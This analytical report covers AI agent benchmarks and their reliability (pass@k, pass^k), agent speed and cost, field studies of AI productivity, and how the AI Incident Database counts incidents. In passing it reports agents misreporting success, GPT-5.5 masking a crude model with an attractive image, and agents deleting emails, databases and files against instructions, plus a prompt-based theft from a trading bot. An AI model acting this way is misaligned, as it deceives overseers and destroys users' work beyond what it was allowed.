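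Contamination is harder to limit. OSWorld's tasks and reference files are public, and Epoch AI rates the risk as medium, though it knew of no case of an agent downloading the answers. Remembering a task probably helps less on OSWorld than in coding, because the agent still has to carry out the steps on a working machine. Memorized OSWorld answers also can't explain why the best agents did very well on Artificial Analysis' newer test with Microsoft's office programs. So contamination may account for some of the points near the top, but is unlikely to explain most of the rise.

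Of these faults, only unearned credit could in principle produce nearly the whole rise, since a program reached 73% on OSWorld without doing any of the work. The best evidence that it did not is Cui and colleagues' review of successful runs, but the stronger of their two agents scored only 55.9%. The runs behind scores of 86% and 90% need the same check. Outside reviewers could do it by watching XLANG Lab's public recordings of about 300 successful runs per agent.

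## What repeated runs show about reliability

Most benchmark scores come from a single attempt at each task, and perfect checkers wouldn't change that. Such a score estimates how many tasks in a set an agent will complete, but someone who gives an agent the same job every week can't use it to judge whether the job will go well every time.

Suppose two agents both score 80%. The first has an 80% chance of success on every task. The second always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest. Running each task eight times reveals this difference, which a single run per task can't show. The first agent succeeds eight times out of eight on about 17% of tasks (0.8⁸), and the second does so on 80%. The first also solves practically every task at least once in eight attempts, while the second still solves only 80%.

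Researchers use two measures for this. pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the share on which all k runs succeed. If an agent has a chance p of completing a task in each independent run, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The benchmark's figures for pass@k and pass^k are averages over all tasks. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) traces pass@k to 2021 research on models that write code, and pass^k to the customer-service test τ-bench.

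Researchers estimate p, the agent's chance of completing a task in a single run, from repeated runs. If an agent completes a task in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain no failure, so the task counts as 60% toward pass^2. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) instead squares the observed success rate, which gives 64% and is slightly too high on average. It also discards runs that failed because a virtual machine died or credit ran out. That makes sense for studying the agent, but it leaves out failures that would also leave a user without a result.

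An agent's overall score can stay the same between runs while many of its results on individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in each of two runs on 278 tasks, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time. It passed about 24 tasks that it had failed in the first run, and failed about 24 that it had passed. If every task had been equally hard for the model, about half of the outcomes would have changed, so GPT-5 mini was closer to the second agent in the example than to the first.

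### Why the same agent fails the second time

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran Agent S3, with GPT-5 as its model, ten times on OSWorld. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% in all ten runs. The outcome therefore varied between runs on roughly four tasks in ten.

They then looked for causes, running each task three times in each setting. The first row of the table gives the ordinary success rate, and the other rows give pass^3.

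| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, original instructions | 57.6% | 70.2% | 50.8% |
| pass^3, original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| pass^3, desktop looks different | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| pass^3, clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| pass^3, retries after "that failed" | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| pass^3, retries after specific feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
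| pass^3, clarified, with a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| pass^3, clarified, with the plan revised once | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

The researchers compared results task by task to judge whether a change made a difference. In McNemar's test, b is the number of tasks that become reliable, meaning that they now pass all three runs, and c is the number that stop being reliable. The test statistic is (b − c)² ÷ (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 95% level. A second test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, also takes account of smaller changes, such as a task going from one success in three runs to two.

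**Chance during execution.** Language models normally choose each word with some randomness. With this turned off, two of three smaller models gained about 20 reliable tasks each, but the third, a Qwen model, lost 20. All three still passed fewer tasks three times than once, so random word choice can't fully explain the inconsistency. Small differences in what the screen shows may also contribute. When the researchers changed only the wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone, Claude lost a net 20 reliable tasks. GPT-5 lost 10, which was not statistically significant.

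Some task instructions were ambiguous. One said, "Make Times New Roman the default Font." GPT-5 changed the default for the open document, but the checker required a change to the default for all future documents. The researchers had a model rewrite the instructions to state what each checker tests, then corrected 25 of the 361 rewrites by hand because those had made the task impossible or too easy. With the new instructions, GPT-5 reliably completed a net 48 more tasks and Claude 22 more. Kimi's gain of 9 was not statistically significant on this test.

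Part of this gain comes from working around faulty tests. In one task the user asks for five addresses, but the checker accepts only three, and the "clarified" instruction specifies three. In another, the user wants to turn off "Dim screen when inactive", and Claude did so, but the checker tests a different setting. A real user could not have prevented these failures by being more careful. Clarification also raised GPT-5's ordinary success rate by 10.5 points, almost as much as it raised pass^3, so it mostly helped GPT-5 solve more tasks and did little to make it more consistent.

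Specific feedback after a failed attempt helped more than clarification in advance, raising Kimi's pass^3 from 35.7% to 63.4%. The agent had up to five retries, and the feedback came from a simulated user who had access to the checker's verdict, whereas real users would have to notice the failure themselves.

An agent may change its approach between runs, for example by filling a spreadsheet through the menus in one run and with a script in the next. The researchers had a model compare each agent's successful and failed runs and write a plan for later runs. After two rounds, GPT-5 was reliable on a net 27 more tasks. Claude was reliable on 15 fewer after the first round and was still slightly below its starting point after the second. The researchers suspect this was because Claude prefers to use code, and the tool that reviewed its runs often can't detect what code has changed. GPT-5's gains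 may not come from consistency alone, because a plan drawn from successful runs also tells the agent what works.

Of the three causes, ambiguity has the strongest evidence. Agents could resolve much of it by asking questions, but they rarely do. *DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) let agents question a simulated user, yet tasks that required a question still had the lowest success rates for both models analyzed.

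### Newer agents and harder work

Agents have become much more consistent between runs on short tasks. In September, *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 OSWorld tasks. It solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times and six tasks never. Its pass@5 was therefore 88% and its pass^5 was 84%, a gap of 4 points. GPT-5's gap over ten runs was 42 points. Fewer runs narrow the gap, and *cua-speedrun* excluded tasks that depend on the live internet, but neither probably explains a difference this large.

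On the 44 tasks that Astra solved at least once, it failed in 2 of 220 runs, or about 1%. The six tasks it never solved may include some that are impossible, given the share of invalid tasks in OSWorld.

Agents are much less consistent on professional work. DeskCraft has 538 tasks, many of them in specialized programs such as Blender for 3D modeling and Kdenlive for video editing. On a subset of the standard tasks, Kimi-K2.6 succeeded 28.7% of the time in a single attempt and solved 45.6% of the tasks at least once in six attempts. On tasks where the user adds or changes instructions along the way, the figures were 27.0% and 38.8%. If the single-attempt figure is an average over the same six runs, Kimi-K2.6 succeeded about 63% of the time on the standard tasks it solved at least once, and its pass^6, the share of tasks solved in all six runs, was at most about 25%.

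Other hard tests show the same pattern. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), which covers planning and optimization problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 11 of 34 hard tasks in at least one of three runs but solved only one in all three. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores were two to three times lower when they had to solve a task in all three runs (pass^3) than when one success was enough (pass@3). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that models trained to reason before answering were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability had improved less than their accuracy. These results mostly concern models older than GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may have narrowed since.

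A small gap between pass@k and pass^k can mean that an agent fails consistently. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash failed all 18 tasks of one type in all three attempts.

### Time and cost per task

Repeated attempts are useful only if they are fast and cheap enough, and in 2025 they often weren't. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) reported in *OSWorld-Human* that an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which takes a person less than 30 seconds. They timed Agent S2, then the leading open-source system, on 37 OSWorld tasks. Calls to a large model to plan the next step or review the last one took up 75% to 94% of the time. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones because the harness sent the model the whole history of the task each time.

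Abhyankar and colleagues also worked out the necessary steps for all 369 tasks by hand. Leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. When the researchers gave less credit for successes that took extra steps, the score of Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 fell from 41.4% to 28.2%. It fell to 17.4% when they counted a series of actions that needs only one look at the screen as a single step.

Agents are now much faster. The table shows some results from Aggarwal and colleagues, who ran every agent on the same type of virtual machine. The scores include partial credit, the times and costs include failed attempts, and the costs cover only the model.

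| Test | Agent and reasoning effort | Score | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 seconds | $0.53 |
| OSWorld | Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 seconds | $0.11 |
| OSWorld | Kimi K3, maximum | 89.6% | 444 seconds | $0.50 |
| OSWorld | GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 61.8% | 74 seconds | $0.01 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 76.9% | 21 minutes | $8.18 |
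| OSWorld 2.0 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 59.9% | 34 minutes | $2.91 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5, low | 52.1% | 23 minutes | $10.01 |

On short tasks, the fastest agents now take about as long as the students who set OSWorld's human baseline. The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes a person 1.6 hours, and the fastest agents are several times faster. The agents' times depend on the setup, though, and OpenAI's own figure for Astra on OSWorld 2.0 was about 40 minutes.

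Success rates alone would hide most of these differences. Three of the OSWorld agents in the table have success rates within 2 points of each other, but Kimi K3 takes almost five times as long as Astra, and Astra costs almost five times as much as Gemini. Lower reasoning effort doesn't always save time. An older Gemini model took 492 seconds per task at low effort and 268 at medium, because at low effort it kept repeating actions that didn't work.

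Additional successes can be very expensive. In the first results for *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 7.6 more tasks in every hundred than GPT-5.5 but cost about $47 more per task, or about $620 for each additional success.

Dong and colleagues recommend reporting the cost per verified success, which is

cost per verified success = total cost of all attempts and checks ÷ number of verified successes

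Including the cost of checking results matters a lot now that attempts are cheap. If a worker who earns $30 an hour spends one minute checking each result, the check costs $0.50, more than four times the price of a Gemini run on OSWorld. Dong and colleagues also want to measure how many tasks an agent completes before a deadline, since some links and prompts disappear before a slow agent can click them.

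### Which figure matters to a user

A high pass@k is useful when failures are easy to catch. If a program's tests show at once whether a fix works, a developer can let an agent try several times and keep the version that passes. The first agent in the opening example would succeed within three attempts on more than 99% of tasks, while the second would gain nothing from retries.

Benchmarks reset the machine after every attempt, which makes retries look better than they are. In an office, the second attempt starts with whatever the first one left behind, such as a half-completed form or a sent email. The agent's own account of its work is also a poor check, because many failed runs in Artificial Analysis' test ended with the agent reporting success.

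If failures are hard to notice or impossible to undo, pass^k is the relevant figure, with k set to the number of times the agent will do the job before anyone checks. An agent that gets 99% of payments right has an 18% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 payments. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents on business software, reports pass^5 and leaves out pass@k because its designers don't expect people to retry tasks repeatedly.

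Even pass^k may overstate reliability for this purpose, since it is measured by repeating an identical task on an identical machine. Next month's invoices will have different suppliers and perhaps a new layout, and changing just the wallpaper and a few other cosmetic settings made Claude less reliable.

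## Agents observed in real work

People who give agents real work choose which jobs to hand over, step in when something goes wrong and decide what to do with the result, and each of these choices affects the figures.

### OpenAI's records of its own research

AI companies have unusually detailed records of agents' work because their researchers use agents all day on company systems. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

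For the September edition, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether each task had succeeded, and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Task length is an estimate of how long a person would take. Open-ended requests, such as working out why a model got worse, seldom have a clear outcome, so the success rate mostly describes tasks that do. OpenAI updated the method for November, but this limitation probably remains.

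The remaining 54% include tasks that succeeded with human help, which don't count as unaided. In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI put unaided success at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) overlooks the role of human help and treats the other 75% as failures.

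The gap between 79% and 25% also shows how much the overall success rate depends on the choice of tasks. Suppose researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work. If monitoring made up 20% of the tasks, the overall success rate would be 36%. If it made up 60%, the rate would be 57%, with no change in the agents. That increase is almost as large as the one OpenAI reported. Its researchers' use of agents for monitoring did grow substantially between January and August, and the company warns that changes in what people delegate may have affected the trend.

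People also hand over harder work as agents improve, which lowers the rate. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who requested at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in about half a year. Grouping tasks by length removes part of this effect, but a three-hour task in October may still be harder than one in March. The rise from 23% to 46% is good evidence that agents finished more of what researchers gave them, but weaker evidence that they became twice as good.

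Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. The figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

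### Twice as many pull requests

A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to check before it is merged into a program. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

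To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after first using the tools. They then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Their preferred model has a jump when a developer starts and a further gain that grows with use:

output compared with before = e^(0.11 + 0.025 × ln(1 + AI-written lines so far))

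The jump alone is about 12%. At 50,000 lines the formula gives 1.46, the study's main estimate at the usage level of April 2026. The rest of the doubling happened at about the same time for everyone at the company, whether or not they used the tools. It could have come from better models, automated reviewers or something unrelated to AI, so He and colleagues place the total effect of AI between about 1.5 and 2.09 times.

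Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and productive people accumulate AI-written lines faster. Two other statistical methods gave average gains from adoption of roughly 14% to 18%, but neither result was statistically significant at the usual level.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total number of pull requests, so the developers apparently did not split the same work into smaller pieces to meet a target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in pull requests.

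Reviewers took on much of the added work. The company's total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that measure would not detect slow damage such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain.

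This company was close to a best case, with no limit on AI spending and many new projects. In codebases started since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older ones, the gain was 12% and not statistically significant.

Human review is also becoming less common elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace of AI. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

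### From written code to used software

A merged pull request is still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the later stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

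| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 1.3 times |

In the table, coding activity is measured by commits, which rose 180%, and output is measured by releases, which rose 30%. Some of the difference may not be a real loss. AI may write longer code for the same job, and a team that publishes a new version every month may keep that schedule while putting more into each version.

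Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. Their model combines AI's output with human effort at each stage, and an elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human work. If the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, the model gives

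output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

In this made-up case, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because human effort stays the same.

Even releases don't show whether anyone wanted the software. The researchers also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found more new apps but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also exclude software that companies build for internal use, where much of the benefit could be.

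### Randomized trials and the people who refused to work without AI

In both of these studies, developers chose whether to use AI. A randomized trial removes that choice. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three company experiments in which a random subset of 4,867 developers got an early tool that suggested code as they typed. Those with the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

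METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, randomized tasks instead of people. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

The result seemed to contradict benchmarks, and METR (2025) worried that readers would conclude that AI tools were useless in general. The result applied to experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew well, and it is now out of date.

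METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect, and METR considers both results unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

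More developers now declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to decline. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they did not want to do by hand. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose AI saves no time on half of a developer's work and halves the time needed for the rest. If the developer submits only the work where AI saves no time, the trial will show no effect, even though AI cuts the total time by 25%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low.

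Other problems are harder to correct for. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not easily say how long the first task had taken. Some also chose different kinds of tasks because AI was good at them, and time saved on those is not necessarily time saved on the work they would otherwise have done.

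Randomizing by developer instead of by task would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but even fewer enthusiasts would agree to work entirely without AI. In July 2026, METR still considered it very difficult to measure accurately how much AI speeds up researchers.

### Freelance projects that clients paid for

The Remote Labor Index gives the whole job to the agent, which avoids the question of how people use AI. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built it with the data company Scale AI. Scale AI says they chose freelance projects because each one is self-contained and has a clear brief and a price. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200.

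The Decoder reports that the 240 projects come from 358 verified freelancers. The projects cover 23 fields, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, and many involve design, architecture, video or sound. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic images of a new version of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone.

Human evaluators compare the agent's files with those of the paid professional. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good, by the standard of a client who has to accept it. The best agent reached 2.5% when the index first appeared. In the latest update, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. (The Decoder gives Fable 5 as 16.1%, but 15.8% fits 38 of 240 projects, and 16.1% doesn't fit any whole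 number.)

The rise from 6 projects to 38 is far too large to be luck, but the agents' setup changed as well as the models. The newer agents had a full desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized each draft until it approved one. The spending limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. If Fable 5 spent the full $150 on every project, each acceptable project would cost about $950, compared with an average price of about $600 for the professionals' work.

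Longer projects were no harder for the agents than shorter ones. A piece of digital art may take a person hours and a model minutes, but models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. The Center for AI Safety therefore concludes that time horizons don't suit this range of work.

### How the gains compare with benchmark scores

The recent studies mostly show, as benchmarks do, that agents have improved. Tests on paid work can also show progress that no longer appears in scores on an easy benchmark. On OSWorld, Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are less than 2 points apart. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, although its larger budget may have helped.

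Time horizons in OpenAI's data grew at a similar pace to those METR found on its own tasks, but they were much shorter. If the same kind of S-shaped curve applies, OpenAI's two length bands give a rough estimate: the length of task that agents completed unaided half the time rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. The working week reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's latest tasks is about 18 times the October figure. Messier work and differences in whose hours are counted may explain part of this gap, and OpenAI's researchers may also stop agents before they finish.

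OpenAI's success rate is probably higher than it would be across all of its research, because people tend to delegate tasks they expect to work. METR's second trial had the opposite bias, because developers held back the tasks best suited to AI. The Remote Labor Index includes work that few people would yet give to an unsupervised agent, which helps explain why its scores are so low.

The standard for acceptable work matters about as much. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while people accepted 8.3%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 17.9% and 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an attractive picture from an image generator to hide how crude its 3D model was, and a judge would have to open the 3D model to see the flaws.

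Some of the remaining differences arise only because the studies use different units. A developer who takes 18% less time per task, as METR's returning developers did, would finish about 22% more tasks in the same hours. The main estimate from He and colleagues is a 46% gain in pull requests per month, but a developer running several agents at once can submit more pull requests without finishing any of them sooner.

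## Incident databases edited by people

Evidence about the harm AI does comes largely from news articles that people have collected and sorted. The yearly totals in the AI Index come from one such collection, the AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor began as a spreadsheet in 2018 and opened to the public in 2020. The database held 6,173 reports in May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk at a US government workshop. Anyone can submit a report, and people review each one. The talk's closing credits list Daniel Atherton as the only member of the editing team.

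### An agent, an inbox and five questions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described on X how she had lost control of an AI agent working in her email. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that can work for its user around the clock. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her main inbox it started deleting emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

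The AI Incident Database recorded this as *Incident 1542* (2026). Its entry adds Yue's explanation that the agent lost the instruction during context compaction, when an agent shortens the earlier part of a long session to make room for more.

Atherton and McGregor's guide for editors has them enter the article first, as a report, and then decide whether it supports an incident. Atherton and McGregor give five questions for that decision:

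- Is there a specific event?
- Can the editor identify an AI system, even if not the exact model?
- Did the AI help to cause the harm?
- Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

For the third question, editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI. If a company collects data to train AI and leaks it through ordinary poor security, the leak doesn't qualify, because no AI caused it. For the fourth, a near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. It is a near miss if a worker cuts the power to a dangerously moving robot, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. Better built-in safeguards should therefore lower the count of near misses.

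Incident 1542 qualifies with a single report, a Business Insider article based on Yue's own account. The entry's title says the agent "reportedly tried" to delete emails, while TechBriefly reports that it deleted more than 200. The OECD's automated monitor also has an entry for the case, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), which puts the number in the hundreds. The case qualifies whether Yue stopped the agent in time, which would be a near miss, or lost 200 emails, which would be harm. But anyone who wants to count only actual harm has to determine from the sources which happened.

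The guide also excludes most of what benchmarks measure. A model error that stays inside a test doesn't count, so the database leaves out an agent's ruined spreadsheet in OSWorld, but it can include an agent breaking into real outside systems during a test. A false legal citation counts if a lawyer files it in court, but not if the lawyer catches it in a private draft. Much of the failed office work in the harder benchmarks would stay out even if it happened in a real office, because no newspaper will report an error as minor as an expense claim with the wrong location, which inconveniences only one accountant.

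### What makes one incident

Before creating an entry, the editor searches the existing ones, because another article about the same event belongs in the existing entry as another report. A later lawsuit or recall doesn't count as a new incident either. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates months later, the editor adds the regulator's notice to the original entry. In spring 2026 the database had roughly four reports for every incident.

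Every few months Atherton publishes a list of new entries, which vary widely in scale. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for November 2025 to January 2026 lists as one incident a set of fake investment advertisements that took 500 million kronor from 5,000 Swedes. The roundup for May to July 2026 lists two separate incidents in which scammers sent a Florida family an AI-generated picture of its missing dog to get money for a supposed vet's bill.

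If the same AI system causes similar harm in a similar way, Atherton and McGregor call the later event a variant, and the database groups it under the first case instead of listing it separately. So if a second OpenClaw user lost emails in the same way, the total might not change. But editors can apply this rule only when they know which system was involved, and with scams they usually don't. The batch that ended in January has five separate entries for scams or fake promotions that used Elon Musk's likeness. If editors follow the rule as written, repeated scams raise the total more than repeated failures of one popular agent do. Editors may depart from the rule, and they have given Waymo's robotaxis many separate entries.

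Editors have to use the most judgment when counting coordinated campaigns. They normally count an influence operation with hundreds of fake posts as one incident. The guide's second version (October 2026) explicitly lets them also record one part of the campaign as a separate incident if that part has its own victim, date or consequence. The same report can then support two incidents.

### Three dates and a total that keeps moving

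Incident 1542 is dated February 23, 2026, but its database entry was created 115 days later, on June 18. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to use the date of the event or, in an ongoing case, the date of the first known harm. If neither is available, editors use the date of a lawsuit or investigation or, failing that, of the first public report. The yearly series in the AI Index must also use event dates, since it starts in 2012, well before the database existed.

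The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* includes a chart of reporting lag, the time between an event and the first published report of it. This chart would show very little of the 115-day delay in Yue's case, because news sites picked up the story within about a day and nearly all of the delay came between publication and entry in the database.

According to Stanford HAI, the annual count stayed under 100 until 2022, then rose to 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. But TechRound, a technology news site, reports that Cybernews examined every entry for 2025 and found 346.

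The most likely explanation for the gap of 16 is that Cybernews counted earlier than Stanford, though TechRound doesn't give the date of Cybernews's count. The database can grow by that much within weeks. In Atherton's list for November to January, 17 incidents from 2025 come after the first one from 2026, so the database must have added them during January. If Cybernews counted at the start of that month, those entries alone would have raised its count from 346 to 363.

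The figure of 362, which Stanford published in April 2026, is also out of date. At least 37 of the 148 entries added to the database from May to July concern events in 2025, so the total for that year has probably passed 400, unless editors removed or merged many others. The totals for earlier years also grow. The batch that ended in January contained seven incidents from 2024, four from 2023 and one from 2020 (a doctored campaign video from an election in Delhi).

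Totals can also fall, because editors merge duplicates and may reclassify or remove an entry if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved. When editors merge two names for one company, that company's count rises without any new incident. The rules also change over the years. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that after eight years the database is still refining its criteria for what to admit. Editors don't rework every old entry when the guide changes, so the totals for 2022 and 2025 rest on somewhat different standards.

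### Searching in Kosovo

The pace of new entries depends on how much time the editor has and where they look. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for August to October 2025 covers 101 incident numbers. The count was 108 for the next three months, 109 for February to April 2026, and 148 for May to July. The database has since reached at least Incident 1783, which appears on its page for *Large language model developers* and is 165 numbers past the end of the May to July batch.

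Part of the jump to 148 came from searches through older news, and Atherton warns against reading it as a sharp rise in harm.

Kosovo is the clearest example. Atherton saw reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election, began reading the local press, and then looked for earlier cases that media outside Kosovo had ignored. Kosovo has fewer than two million people, but the list for May to July contains 15 incidents from there, about a tenth of the total. Two of these incidents involve fake videos of voters arriving at airports from abroad, in one case to support Albin Kurti, the leader of the party Vetëvendosje, and in the other to oppose him.

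Atherton grouped 25 incidents in that batch as political, and 14 of them are from Kosovo. Without those 14, the political group would have had 11 incidents, down from 16 in the previous batch. Six of the Kosovo incidents happened in 2025, so one editor's reading in the spring of 2026 also raised the 2025 total after Stanford had published it.

The entries still describe real reports, and Atherton had a good reason for collecting them, which was to preserve cases that the international press overlooks. However, the search affects the comparison between the two yearly totals because it raised the capture probability for one country without changing the amount of harm. It also suggests that the database misses many incidents elsewhere, since a similar search in another small country with its own language and a contested election would probably find a similar cluster.

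Atherton had done something similar a few months earlier. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April 2026 describes concentrated searches of news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans. The incidents found include fake medical advertisements from Croatia and Bulgaria, many from 2024, and a 2023 scam video that used the likeness of the footballer Luka Modrić.

### How few of the entries concern agents

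Atherton sorts each batch by theme. The groups overlap somewhat and their names change slightly between batches, but they are similar enough to compare. The table combines two groups from the earlier batch, agent failures (7) and cybersecurity (5), to match the later batch.

| Theme | February to April 2026 | May to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 |
| Political media and influence campaigns | 16 | 25 |
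| Errors in legal, policy and news documents | 10 | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 |
| Sexual images and abuse | 11 | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| Agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse | 12 | 11 |
| Chatbots and personal harm | 9 | 11 |
| Policing and other institutional decisions | 7 | 8 |
| Profiling, pricing, employment and gambling | 3 | 5 |
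| All | 109 | 148 |

The total rose by 36%, while the group that includes agents fell from 12 to 11. The largest increase was in vehicles and robots. Atherton says the clusters on autonomous vehicles and Kosovo partly reflect what the editors were working through. Scams and political media together account for 52 of the 148.

Some of the 11 incidents also involve people exploiting AI systems rather than agents going wrong. In one case, according to Google, a criminal group used its Gemini model to build fake websites for text-message scams. In another, someone reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to get a trading bot to hand over $200,000 in cryptocurrency. Incident 1542 is one of the few in which an agent damaged the work of the person who had started it.

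The earlier batch had more of these agent cases, and Atherton remarked on an increase at the time. Anthropic's Claude Code reportedly deleted a company's live database along with its backups. Google's Antigravity erased a user's whole drive while trying to clear a cache, and Claude Cowork allegedly deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop. These failures are serious, and plausible for agents with permission to delete files. But seven cases in three months are too few to show a trend, and the next batch left out several agent cases from late July that Atherton had not yet processed.

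The Cybernews analysis of 2025 shows a similar mix on a larger scale. Of its 346 incidents, 179 involved fake audio, video or images, and 132 involved fraud. Most entries did not name an AI product. ChatGPT appeared in 35, and Claude, Gemini and Grok in 11 each.

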